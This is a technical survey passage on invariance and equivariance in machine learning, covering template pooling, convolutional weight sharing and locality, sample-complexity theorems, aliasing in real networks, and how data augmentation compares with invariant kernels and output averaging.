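A representation can separate orbits and still put very different ones almost on top of each other. A target that varies gently from orbit to orbit then becomes a steep function of the representation, which takes more examples to learn. The distortion of a representation measures this problem. It is the largest factor by which the representation stretches distances between orbits, divided by the smallest, so the ideal value is 1. For maximum pooling with many random templates, *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound that grows slightly faster than |G|^2.5. For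 a group of four elements, the bound is about 886. Mathematicians know the best distortion that any representation can achieve in only a few cases, where it is much smaller. For rotations of the plane by multiples of 90 degrees, which form a group of four elements, it is 1.53. The upper bound covers every group of the same size, so it may be very loose for a particular one.

The extra information that a selective representation keeps helps only if the learner has enough labels to use it. Mathe and colleagues also classified organs in 3D scans, using a network equivariant under the 24 rotations of a cube. With all 971 training scans, bispectral pooling reached 78.5% accuracy and maximum pooling 73.6%. With 500 scans, the bispectral network was still more accurate than the maximum-pooling network trained on all 971. With 250 or fewer, the two did not differ significantly. On microscope images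 of tissue, with a group of only eight rotations, they found no significant difference at any training-set size.

Invariance and selectivity alone do not determine how many examples a learner needs. On the spherical digits, a convolutional network built for the sphere was 13 percentage points more accurate than the bispectrum classifier when both had 100 training examples, and it stayed more accurate at every size below the full training set.

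### When only part of the orbit is visible

The identity behind the template movies requires transformations that preserve inner products. Enlarging an image does not preserve them, since it changes the image's length as a vector. Anselmi and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from each image and template and divide by the length, which cancels the change. But an image and a higher-contrast copy of it then become identical, unless the system stores the mean and length separately.

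Compactness is a harder condition to meet. Shifts along an unbounded line and changes of scale do not form compact groups, so a system can pool only over a limited range of them. If shifting an object moves some of the non-zero responses out of that range, the pooled value changes.

The localization condition rules this out. It requires every transformation that gives a non-zero response to lie inside the pooling range both before and after the object moves. For example, suppose an object on a line extends 10 pixels to each side of its centre, a template extends 5 pixels to each side, and the system pools over shifts of up to 40 pixels in each direction. The object and template overlap only if their centres are less than 15 pixels apart, so the non-zero responses stay inside the pooling range if the object moves by no more than 40 − 15 = 25 pixels. With a template one pixel wide, this limit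 rises to about 30 pixels.

Small templates thus give the widest invariance to shifts. By a similar argument, templates that contain only a narrow band of spatial frequencies give the widest invariance to changes of scale. No pattern can be narrow in both space and frequency, and the best compromise is a Gabor function, a wave whose amplitude follows a bell curve. Anselmi and colleagues conclude that Gabor functions are the optimal templates for invariance to both shifts and scale. They state this as a theorem, but their argument relies on a step they call a conjecture.

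The localization condition concerns only invariance, and the templates that satisfy it best can be poor at telling objects apart. The responses of a one-pixel template, which is the same as (1,0,0,0) in the list example, are the brightness values of the pixels, so an image and a scrambled copy of it get the same signature.

Invariance can only be approximate for transformations that do not form a group, such as a head turning or a face changing expression. The templates can then no longer be arbitrary, but must change in the same way as the new object. To recognise a new face from another angle, for example, a system needs movies of turning faces. Anselmi and colleagues treat a large turn as a series of small ones, each close to a linear transformation of the picture, and give each its own group of frames. They report that a model of this kind recognised new faces from a single view despite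 rotation in depth. In a test with shifts, replacing half of the frames with frames from other templates made very little difference, so the movies do not have to be perfect.

### Clutter and stacked layers

A signature describes everything inside the pooling range. If a cup stands next to a kettle, the kettle also produces responses, and the signature no longer matches that of the cup alone. Clutter that resembles random noise changes the signature only slightly because its inner products with the templates are close to zero, but those of a structured object such as a kettle may not be.

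Pooling over smaller windows reduces the problem, since some windows will contain only the cup. It also preserves information about how parts are arranged. A single layer that pools small templates over the whole frame can detect that an image contains two eyes and a mouth, but not where they are.

This is one reason to stack layers. Each layer pools over small windows and passes on a map of signatures, one per window. The map is equivariant, meaning that if the object shifts, its signatures shift with it. The next layer compares the map with its own templates and pools over larger windows. Signatures at low layers are invariant to small movements of a part, and those at higher layers to larger movements of the whole object. Anselmi and colleagues prove that any given shift leaves the signature unchanged from some layer upward, provided the windows eventually become large enough to contain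 the object in both positions. Convolutional networks are a special case of this scheme.

Stacking also handles distortions that look like a simple shift or stretch within each small window but not across the whole image. But a network cannot in general remove shifts completely in one layer and rotations in the next. Anselmi and colleagues conjecture that the top signature of a stack still identifies the image if the system keeps the mean and length from every layer. They also expect any purely feedforward stack to fail in the hardest cases of clutter.

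### Stability to deformation

Stéphane Mallat's scattering transform, introduced in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012), is designed to be invariant to shifts and to change only slightly when the image is slightly deformed. If a deformation moves each point x of the image by τ(x), the representation may change by at most a constant times the size of the image times the sum of the largest slope and the largest curvature of τ. A pure shift has no slope or curvature, so it must change nothing, and a 1% stretch may cause a change of at most about 1% of the constant times the image's size. The power spectrum is invariant to shifts but does not meet this requirement, because a 1% stretch turns a wave with 200 cycles across the picture into one with about 198, which appears in the power spectrum as a different frequency. The scattering transform avoids this by using wavelets, which are short waves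 that each respond to a broad band of frequencies. It takes the absolute value of each wavelet's response, applies wavelets again to the result, and averages over positions at each stage. This loses some selectivity, and Mathe and colleagues describe the transform as stable but generally incomplete because it discards the relative phases between scales. The signatures of Anselmi and colleagues have a weaker kind of stability, in which the signatures of two images differ by no more than the distance between the images' orbits. This is a weak guarantee for finely striped images, where a slight stretch can change almost every pixel, and Anselmi and colleagues acknowledge that Mallat's property does not hold for their signatures in general. Cahill and colleagues, however, prove a bound similar to Mallat's for shifts and maximum pooling with suitable templates.

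### The hypothesis about the visual cortex

The construction grew out of neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the cat's visual cortex. Simple cells respond to a bar at a particular orientation and place, while complex cells respond to the same bar over a range of places. In the theory, each simple cell stores one frame of a template movie in its connection strengths, and a complex cell pools the simple cells that store frames of the same movie. The cells could learn which frames belong together from timing, because images that follow each other within a fraction of a second usually show the same object.

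Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations*, conjectured that the main purpose of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects, is to compute invariant and selective signatures. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, inferred that the brain should then have separate regions for different classes of object, because templates help only with objects that transform in the same way. The brain does have separate regions for classes such as faces and bodies.

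Most of the early evidence was agreement with what neuroscientists already knew, namely that the brain has regions for faces and that many cells in the first visual area, V1, have Gabor-like responses. Experiments by Nuo Li and James DiCarlo gave more direct support. They changed which images followed one another and found that individual neurons high in the ventral stream changed their preferences accordingly.

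Later findings agree with the idea that invariance builds up from stage to stage. *Study on Representation Invariances of CNNs and Human Visual Information Processing* (2020) found signs of invariance along the whole human ventral stream, with stronger signs in higher areas. This evidence is indirect, because the study inferred invariance from how well features of artificial networks predicted brain activity. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used models of individual neurons to generate very different images predicted to excite the same neuron, and confirmed the predictions in living mice. Using a map of the connections between neurons, it also found that V1 neurons were more invariant than the neurons that feed into them, as pooling predicts.

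But these neurons were only partly invariant. One part of a neuron's visual field tolerated shifts of a fine texture, while another required a coarse pattern in a fixed place. The researchers suggest that this arrangement helps find the boundaries of objects, a different purpose from the one Anselmi and colleagues proposed. Neither study tested whether neurons compute anything like the distribution of responses to a template.

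## Convolution, weight sharing and locality

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, an image-recognition network of the early 1980s, alternated layers of local filters with layers that pool their responses, much like the simple and complex cells of Hubel and Wiesel. Modern convolutional networks follow the same plan. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, recount Fukushima's reasoning that if every layer is convolutional, shifting a pattern does not affect the final response. This is true of an idealised network, but most networks in use depart from that ideal. Convolution also has some benefits unrelated to invariance.

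### One filter at every position

The function that subtracts from each entry of a list the entry on its left is a convolution. Its filter has two weights, 1 for the entry itself and −1 for the left neighbour, and the same two weights apply at every position. In general, a filter with weights w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on gives at position i the response

y(i) = Σ w(j) · x(i − j), with the sum over all j,

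counting round the end of the list where necessary. If the input shifts by one place, x(i − 1 − j) takes the place of x(i − j), so the new response at position i is the old response at position i − 1. The whole list of responses has moved one place, which means that the layer is equivariant.

The network then applies a non-linear function to each response, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function is the same at every position, so the layer stays equivariant, as does any stack of such layers. Adding the final responses over all positions gives an invariant number, because a shift only changes their order.

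| Input | Responses | Negative values set to zero | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

The sum counts the separate runs of ones. A threshold at 1.5 therefore distinguishes lists with neighbouring ones from those without, which no linear rule can do. Without the step that removes negative numbers, the sum would be 0 in all three rows.

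A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, so it has 16 weights when the input and output each have four positions. If we write the weights of a convolution in the same 4 × 4 table, each row is the row above moved along by one place, so the table has at most four distinct weights. Behboodi and Cesa (2024) note in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* that convolutions are the most general equivariant linear layers.

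*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* extended the construction to other groups. Signals become functions on the group, and the response at a group element g is Σ w(g⁻¹h)·x(h), summed over all h in the group. For a picture under shifts and 90-degree rotations, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations, producing four response maps. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees rotates each map and moves it to the next position among the four. Later layers apply their filters in the same four orientations, and each filter has weights for all four maps. Pooling over the maps at the end removes the dependence on orientation, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) does this for microscope images. Cohen and Welling replaced the convolutions with group convolutions in a seven-layer network for randomly rotated handwritten digits, trained on 10,000 images. The error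 fell from 5.03% to 2.28%, according to *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) and *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022).

### Sharing, locality and pooling

A typical convolutional network shares its weights across positions, uses small filters and pools over all positions at the end. A designer can choose each of these properties without the others. A filter as long as the signal still shares its weights, so equivariance does not require locality. In a locally connected network, each hidden unit takes input from one small patch, as in a convolutional network, but units at different positions have different weights. If a cup moves, its image therefore reaches units that may never have been trained on a cup.

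Without final pooling over all positions, a convolutional network can be equivariant up to its last convolutional layer and still give an output that depends on position. VGG16, a widely used image classifier from 2014, passes its last feature maps to fully connected layers with separate weights for every position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) compared it with variants that average each map over all positions. On photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, the variants lost accuracy more slowly than VGG16 as the image moved.

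Weight sharing and locality both reduce the number of weights, but this reduction does not explain why convolutional networks do better. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The convolutional networks were more accurate than the fully connected ones regardless of the number of weights.

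### The symmetry of the training algorithm

A wide fully connected network can compute everything that a convolutional network can, since training could in principle set the unneeded weights to zero and make the weights that a convolution shares equal. Proving that the fully connected network needs more labelled examples therefore requires showing that training does not find those weights. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) showed this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* using a symmetry of the training algorithm.

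Stochastic gradient descent usually starts from random Gaussian weights, which favour no direction in the space of inputs. Suppose we apply the same rotation of that space to every training and test input. (This mixes the values of all the pixels, unlike rotating the picture, and the result usually looks like noise.) If we also rotate the initial weights of the first layer, every hidden unit in that layer receives the same number as before, because rotating two vectors together does not change their inner product. The first update to these weights is therefore the original update, rotated, and the same holds at every later step. The trained network then makes the same prediction for each rotated input as the original network makes for the unrotated one. Since rotated Gaussian weights are as likely as unrotated ones, the algorithm does equally well on average on a problem and on any rotated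 copy of it.

A small example shows how rotation symmetry can increase the number of labelled examples an algorithm needs. Each input is a list of d entries, all zero except for one that is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. A network that adds up the entries needs only one example of each sign. An algorithm with the rotation symmetry can base its prediction on a new input only on the training labels and the input's inner products with the training inputs. After fewer than d/2 examples, there is at least an even chance that the new non-zero entry is in a position that no training example covered. All the inner products are then zero whether the entry is +1 or −1, so the algorithm can only guess, and its overall error rate is at least a quarter.

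This argument gives a gap of order d. To get a gap of order d², Li and colleagues use inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers and ask whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. Call the two halves u and v. Because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), a rotation of the input can turn the difference of the two sums into a multiple of the inner product of u and v. Rotating v by U then gives the inner product of u and Uv. An algorithm with the rotation symmetry that learns the original rule must learn the rule for every U equally well. Gaussian inputs look the same in every direction, so the inputs alone don't reveal which rule applies. Specifying U takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, so the number of clearly different rules grows exponentially in d². Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so singling out one rule takes on the order of d² labels.

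The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d. But the network in this theorem fits the task unusually well, because it pools the responses within each half separately, leaving little to learn except which half counts as positive. The label is not invariant to shifts, since moving every entry by d places swaps the halves and reverses the label. The theorem is therefore about weight sharing and pooling in a well-chosen architecture, not shift invariance.

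Li and colleagues' experiments used a shift-invariant version of the task. The inputs were 32 × 32 colour images, and the label was whether the red values had a larger sum of squares than the green values. Convolutional networks with global average pooling consistently beat fully connected networks with up to 10,000 units per layer, both on random pixels and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

One of their regression theorems gives explicit constants for a label that is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian entries, with unknown weights. To reduce the squared error to a tenth of the labels' mean square, an algorithm with the rotation symmetry needs at least 0.9·d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in one of the colour images, these bounds are about 4.25 million and 3,072 examples.

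Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales the correction to each weight separately, lacks the rotation symmetry. It still treats all orderings of the pixels alike, and Li and colleagues show that this also increases the number of examples needed. Their inputs extend the task with (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) to d entries, with two ones that are either adjacent or separated by a single zero. When there are few training examples, some reordering of the entries often turns the test input from one kind into the other while leaving every training input unchanged, so the algorithm has no basis for telling the two kinds apart. It needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of a quarter, whereas nine are enough for a convolutional network to make no errors with 99% probability.

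### What sharing and locality each contribute

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, studied a task closer to that of a cup appearing somewhere in a frame. Each input consists of k patches with d entries each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern (a unit vector) multiplied by +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every patch.

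The comparison is between three networks with k hidden units each. Every unit of the fully connected network takes the whole input. In the locally connected network, each unit takes one patch as input and has its own d weights, while in the convolutional network all the units share the same d weights. All three networks pool in the same way, by suppressing small responses and adding up the rest, so pooling cannot explain any difference between them.

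| Network | First-layer weights | Examples needed, apart from constants and logarithms | With k = 25 and d = 400, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least σ²k²d | at least 250,000 |
| Locally connected | kd | at least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) | 10,000 to 10,625 |
| Convolutional | d | at most σ²(k + d) | at most 425 |

(One summary of the theorem for locally connected networks prints σ²k²d, but the proof and the abstract give σ²kd.)

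To recognise the pattern in a particular patch, the fully connected network has to estimate a direction in kd dimensions, which takes about σ²kd examples with the pattern in that patch. Only one example in k has it there, so the network needs about σ²k²d examples in total. The locally connected network also has to make k estimates, but each involves only d dimensions. The convolutional network uses every example for a single estimate of d numbers. Lahoti and colleagues regard the additional k in the convolutional network's bound as a by-product of how they analysed gradient descent.

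The last column of the table uses the sizes from the centring example, where a frame held 25 separate windows of 400 pixels. At these sizes, locality and sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 23.5, close to the 25 that centring gave. The centring argument compared two upper bounds, for learners whose best predictors differed. Here all three networks can represent the same good predictor, and the larger number in each comparison is a proven minimum, at least for training algorithms with symmetries like those of gradient descent. The task is simpler than recognising a pattern in a photograph, because the pattern always fits exactly into one of the k patches that the filters cover.

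If the pattern does not move, weight sharing may not help. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz consider inputs of n values, each +1 or −1, whose label depends only on k consecutive values at a fixed, unknown place. They prove that gradient descent can train a convolutional network on this task in polynomial time if k grows no faster than log n, and they note that the proof also works for a locally connected network, which does not share weights. Gradient descent fails on a fully connected network of polynomial size, for instance when the label is the product of the k values. The network's random initial weights favour no set of k positions over another, and for n = 100 and k = 7 there are about 16 billion such sets, so the first correction to the weights contains almost no information about the right one. Locality saves computing time here. The labels contain enough information to find the right place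 by trying every position in turn, but gradient descent on a fully connected network does not find it in reasonable time.

Sharing can matter more when the data have structure at several scales. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, generated artificial data with what they call the sparse random hierarchy model. A class produces a sequence of s features, each of these produces s features one level down, and so on for L levels. Every feature has m interchangeable sequences that can stand for it. At each level, every feature lies at a random place among s₀ blanks, so small displacements of the parts are nuisance transformations. The researchers measured how many training examples brought the test error down to 10%. With n classes, and apart from factors that do not depend on s₀, m or n, the number was proportional to

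- (s₀ + 1)^L · n · m^L for locally connected networks,
- (s₀ + 1)² · n · m^L for convolutional networks.

Both numbers grow exponentially with the depth L because of m^L. Weight sharing changes only the factor that comes from the blanks. With one blank per feature, this factor is 4 for both kinds of network at two levels, but at ten levels it is 1,024 without sharing and 4 with it. The formulas are fits to experiments, mostly with two or three levels, so the ten-level figures are extrapolations. Tomasini and Wyart have a rough explanation for the factor of (s₀ + 1)^L without sharing. Each first-layer weight in a locally connected network is connected to one position, which is filled in only one of every (s₀ + 1)^L examples, so detecting how that position relates to the label takes that many times as much data. They could not explain the square in the convolutional formula.

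### Sharing without equivariance

Behboodi and Cesa asked whether the benefit of a convolutional layer comes from equivariance or from sharing alone. They bound the gap between training error and expected error for a network with one group convolution, a pooling step and a final linear layer. With m examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2·b·M₁·M₂/√m + 4·√(2 ln(4/δ)/m).

Here b is the largest norm of an input, M₁ limits the norm of the weight vector in the final layer, and M₂ limits the norms of the weight vectors in the filters. The bound contains neither the number of pixels nor |G|.

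With average pooling, many layers that share weights but are not equivariant have the same bound. For lists of four entries, the bound holds if each row of the 4 × 4 table contains each of the four shared weights once, in any order, so randomly reordering the weights within each row of a convolution does not change it.

Equivariance can still help, because the guarantee only limits how far the expected error can exceed the training error. On a shift-invariant task, a scrambled network may be unable to reach a low training error, or may need very large weights to do so. Behboodi and Cesa note that they assume no symmetry in the data, and that equivariance helps when the data have one.

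In their analysis, local filters reduce the bound beyond what weight sharing achieves, multiplying its main term by √(O/|G|), where O is the largest number of patches that contain any one entry. With 1,000 positions and filters of length 10, each entry lies in ten patches, so the main term falls to a tenth, which corresponds to needing a hundredth as many examples. But short filters can express less. A filter that responds to only B frequencies has to cover at least |G|/B positions, the same conflict between space and frequency that led Anselmi and colleagues to Gabor functions.

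### Why real networks are not exactly shift-invariant

The proof that pooling gives invariance assumes that the filter visits every position. Many networks skip positions to save computation, and a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second response. Azulay and Weiss consider a detector that responds only when a part of an object is exactly at its centre. Suppose its responses are (0,1,0,0) and the layer keeps the first and third, which sum to 0. If the image shifts by one place, the responses become (0,0,1,0) and the kept ones sum to 1. Strides multiply across layers, reaching 60 in each direction in the image classifier InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance should be expected for only one shift in 3,600.

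A less sharply tuned detector avoids the problem. Responses of (1,2,1,0) give a sum of 2 whether the layer keeps the odd or the even positions. This works in general, by the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, if the responses contain no frequency above half the sampling rate. Higher frequencies cause aliasing, which makes a fast wave look like a slow one. For example, a cosine wave with six cycles, sampled at eight evenly spaced points, gives the same numbers as one with two cycles. If the six-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, its samples match those of a two-cycle wave that has moved three times as far to the left.

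Blurring the responses before skipping positions removes much of the error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) found that plain skipping raised a network's relative equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while blurring first kept it to 0.153. Blurring cannot remove all of the error, because the non-linear functions create new high frequencies when they cut off the negative half of a smooth wave. Gruver and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to the error by how quickly its output departs from the correctly transformed output as the input begins to move. They found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from skipped positions and non-linear functions.

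Image borders can also break shift equivariance. Networks usually surround the image with zeros, so filters near the edge respond partly to the edge itself. *UNet-AF* (2026) notes that convolutions do not cause aliasing but lose equivariance if the padding does not match the kind of shift. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) tested a small network with a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling, which would be exactly invariant if its images and padding wrapped around. With zeros at the borders, the prediction stayed the same for only 85% of one-pixel shifts. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) compared a network with wrap-around padding and no pooling to one with zero padding and max pooling. A measure of broken shift symmetry was about a thousand times larger in the second network, but the comparison does not separate the effect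 of padding from that of pooling.

Wrap-around padding gives exact invariance only for images that wrap around. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new column enters on the other side. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by moving the frame one pixel within a larger photograph. A random shift of this kind changed the predicted class for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 2.4% with DINOv2, a large transformer, and 0.95% with a convolutional network that is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts. The internal representations were less stable than the predicted classes. When Shifman and Weiss used each representation to look up the most similar image in the same class, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the result for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 10% with the network that has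 exact wrap-around invariance.

Azulay and Weiss had reported higher figures for older networks. Shifting the frame by one pixel changed 5% to 14% of predictions in the networks they tabulated. Their most widely quoted figure, close to 30%, comes from a test in which they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, making it quite unlike the training images. When they attached classifiers to intermediate layers, predictions from early layers changed less than 5% of the time, and the percentage rose with depth, as expected if each stride adds to the error.

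### Equivariance that networks learn

Image transformers do not have shift equivariance built in. Most cut the image into square patches, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. Gruver and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and other architectures, including transformers, when they compared models of equal accuracy. Across the 410 trained classifiers they examined, the more accurate ones were also more nearly equivariant, whatever the architecture. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the equivariance error more than adding a blur did.

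Learned equivariance is less reliable on unfamiliar images. The models in the same study were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and least equivariant on medical images unlike anything in the training set. Convolutional networks lost about as much equivariance as transformers. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on rotated handwritten digits and obtained an error of 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's network. The transformer had already learned from many other images, so this result does not show that it can do without built-in equivariance when data are scarce.

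Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, built a transformer that is almost exactly equivariant to shifts. They filtered out high frequencies wherever the network skips positions or applies a non-linear function, and they used a form of attention (the operation that combines information from different patches) that is also equivariant to shifts. After a random wrap-around shift by whole pixels, the smaller of their two models gave the same prediction for 99.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary version. Its accuracy on unshifted images was 70.5%, compared with 70.4% for the ordinary version. When they chose the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction for each image, accuracy fell to 69.9% for the new model and 50.9% for the ordinary one. They trained on the whole of ImageNet, so the experiment does not measure how many labels the change might save.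 The change raised the larger model's training time from 69 hours to 487.

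## Augmentation, averaging and standard poses compared

Building invariance into a network can make training much slower. The changes that made the larger alias-free transformer almost exactly shift-equivariant lengthened its training sevenfold. Three other methods use a known symmetry without redesigning the model. Data augmentation trains an ordinary model on transformed copies of the examples. Output averaging trains the model on the original examples only, then averages its predictions over all transformed copies of each new input. Canonicalization moves every input to one standard member of its orbit, in training and in use.

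Kernel ridge regression makes the computing costs easy to compare. The table assumes 1,000 training examples and a group of 30 transformations.

| Method | Kernel values needed for training | Weights to solve for | Kernel values per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant kernel | 30 million | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Augmentation | 900 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Output averaging | 1 million | 1,000 | 30,000 |
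| Canonicalization | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a standard solver, the time to find the weights grows with the cube of their number, so that step takes 27,000 times as long with augmentation as with the other methods. Canonicalization requires the least computation, provided the standard pose is easy to find.

### Why augmentation can equal an invariant kernel

In kernel ridge regression, augmenting the training data with every element of a finite group gives exactly the same predictor as using the invariant kernel, even though augmentation encourages equal predictions only on copies of the training inputs. This holds for any dataset, even one whose labels are not invariant. Mei and colleagues credit the result to a 2019 paper by Li and others.

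The proof uses the symmetry of the augmented training set. The learner minimises the mean squared error over all the copies, plus a penalty on the size of the function f. The proof assumes that transforming two inputs in the same way does not change their similarity, which is true if the kernel depends only on the dot product and the group preserves dot products. Replacing f(x) by f(hx), where h is any element of the group, then only reorders the errors on the copies and does not change the size of the function, so the new function is exactly as good as the old one. But ridge regression has only one best function, since the average of two different, equally good functions would be better than either. The best function must therefore equal all of its transformed versions, so it is invariant.

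An invariant function has the same error on every transformed copy of an example, so its mean error over the copies equals its mean error over the original examples. Augmentation therefore finds the best invariant function for the original examples, and ridge regression with the averaged kernel finds the same function.

To illustrate this numerically, suppose the kernel is the squared dot product, the only training example is (1,1,0,0) with label 1, and the penalty is almost zero.

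| New input | Ordinary kernel | Output averaging | Augmentation or invariant kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

With augmentation, each of the four copies gets a weight of 1/6. The list (1,0,1,0) has a similarity of 1 to every copy, so its prediction is 4/6. With the invariant kernel, the prediction is the averaged similarity, 1, divided by the training example's averaged similarity to itself, 1.5, which is also 4/6.

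The theorems on the sample complexity of invariant kernels therefore also apply to full augmentation. Adding augmentation to an invariant model gives no further benefit, because the transformed copies only repeat corrections the model has already made. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) prove in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* that an equivariant model with an equivariant loss learns the same from a transformed example as from the original.

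### What output averaging leaves out

In the table, output averaging predicts 0.375 for every shift of the training example, although the label is 1. The ordinary predictor was right about the example itself but had learned little about its shifts, so averaging its outputs gives a poor prediction across the whole orbit, including the example. Averaging reduces the mean squared error on the orbit only from 0.53 to 0.39. The 0.14 it removes is the mean square of f⊥, the part of the predictor that averages to zero on each orbit. The remaining 0.39 is error in the invariant part, which averaging does not change.

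In high dimension, almost all of the error can be of this second kind. An ordinary kernel learns an invariant target almost perfectly up to some degree and almost nothing beyond it. The part it has learned is already nearly invariant, so averaging barely changes it. Averaging also cannot supply the missing higher-degree part. Mei and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the error after averaging, showing that it differs from the error before averaging by an amount that vanishes as d grows.

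In the setting that Ghosh and colleagues simulated, for example, averaging the ordinary kernel's outputs would in theory leave two thirds of the target's variance unexplained, twice as much as the invariant kernel or full augmentation leaves.

This is consistent with the strict gain that Elesedy and Zaidi proved for output averaging in linear regression, because the gain in their formula can be large or very small. With 30 weights and 100 noisy examples, the excess error comes entirely from label noise, and averaging over the cyclic shifts removes most of it. With lists of 3,000 entries and only ten noiseless examples, the formula gives an error of 0.997 of the labels' variance before averaging and 0.993 after it, even though an invariant linear function of such a list has a single unknown weight, which one noiseless example would have determined.

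Output averaging therefore helps a learner that has enough examples to fit the target but has also fitted noise. A learner with too few examples to fit the target has to use the symmetry during training.

### Augmentation in other hypothesis classes

The equality between augmentation and invariance depends on special properties of ridge regression. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study what augmentation achieves for an arbitrary class of yes-or-no rules. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for guarantees with a tolerance ε and a confidence 1 − δ.) They assume that the labels are invariant, but not that every member of an orbit is equally likely, so upside-down cars, for example, may never occur in the data. They define augmentation as choosing any rule in the class that fits all the transformed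 copies of the training examples, if there is one.

Two variants of the VC dimension determine the results. The VC dimension across orbits is the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, to which the class can assign yes and no in every combination. The VC dimension of orbits is the same except that it allows only rules in the class that are constant on each of those orbits. For the class of all rules on the sixteen lists of zeros and ones, both variants are 6, while the ordinary VC dimension is 16.

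Suppose first that some rule in the class labels the data and all their transformed copies correctly. Augmentation then needs a number of examples proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the dimension across orbits divided by ε. An algorithm that does not know the group may need far more. For every class, Shao and colleagues construct a group for which the dimension across orbits is at most 5, but any algorithm that does not know the group needs on the order of the ordinary VC dimension divided by ε. They take a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, then randomly pick a group that divides the set into two orbits. A learner that knows the group needs only one label from each orbit, but without that knowledge it has to guess the label of every input it has not seen. Because the result for the uninformed algorithm is a lower bound, it proves a saving in the worst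 case, which a comparison of two upper bounds would not.

Augmentation can nevertheless perform much worse than the best possible method. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from −100 to 100 without zero, and let the nuisance transformation change the sign. Every rule in the class labels exactly 50 of the positive numbers "yes" and everything else "no". The data come only from the 50 positive numbers that the true rule labels "no". After 25 different examples, a learner using augmentation has the label "no" for those 25 numbers and their negatives. But it must choose a rule from the class, so it has to label 50 of the 75 unseen positive numbers "yes". If the true rule was chosen at random, the learner will on average mislabel two thirds of the unseen numbers that can occur, giving an error rate of a third.

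A learner needs no labels here. Every rule labels −7 "no", so if the label is invariant, 7 must be "no" as well. An algorithm can use this reasoning only if it applies the symmetry to the test input, but augmentation applies it only to the training inputs. Shao and colleagues give an algorithm that applies it to the test input and prove that the algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Its sample complexity depends on the dimension of orbits, which is zero in this example. However, it has to build a separate predictor for each test input.

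Augmentation can increase the number of examples a learner needs when some rule in its class fits the original data but none also fits the transformed copies. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in which land birds always appear over land and water birds always appear over water. Swapping the background does not change the species, so it is a nuisance transformation. If the class contains only two rules, "a water background means a water bird" and its opposite, one labelled photograph is enough to choose between them. After augmentation, each bird appears over both backgrounds with the same label, so each rule is right on exactly half of the copies. A learner that receives the augmented set without a record of which photographs are original can only memorise the birds one by one, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of different birds.

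In the bird example, swapping backgrounds turns each rule into the other, so the class is closed under the transformation, as a kernel's function space is. But the example lacks two other properties that the kernel proof uses. There is no unique best rule on the augmented data, and the class does not contain the average of the two rules. When no rule in the class fits the copies, the optimal algorithms of Shao and colleagues have to keep track of which examples are original.

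### Neural networks trained on augmented data

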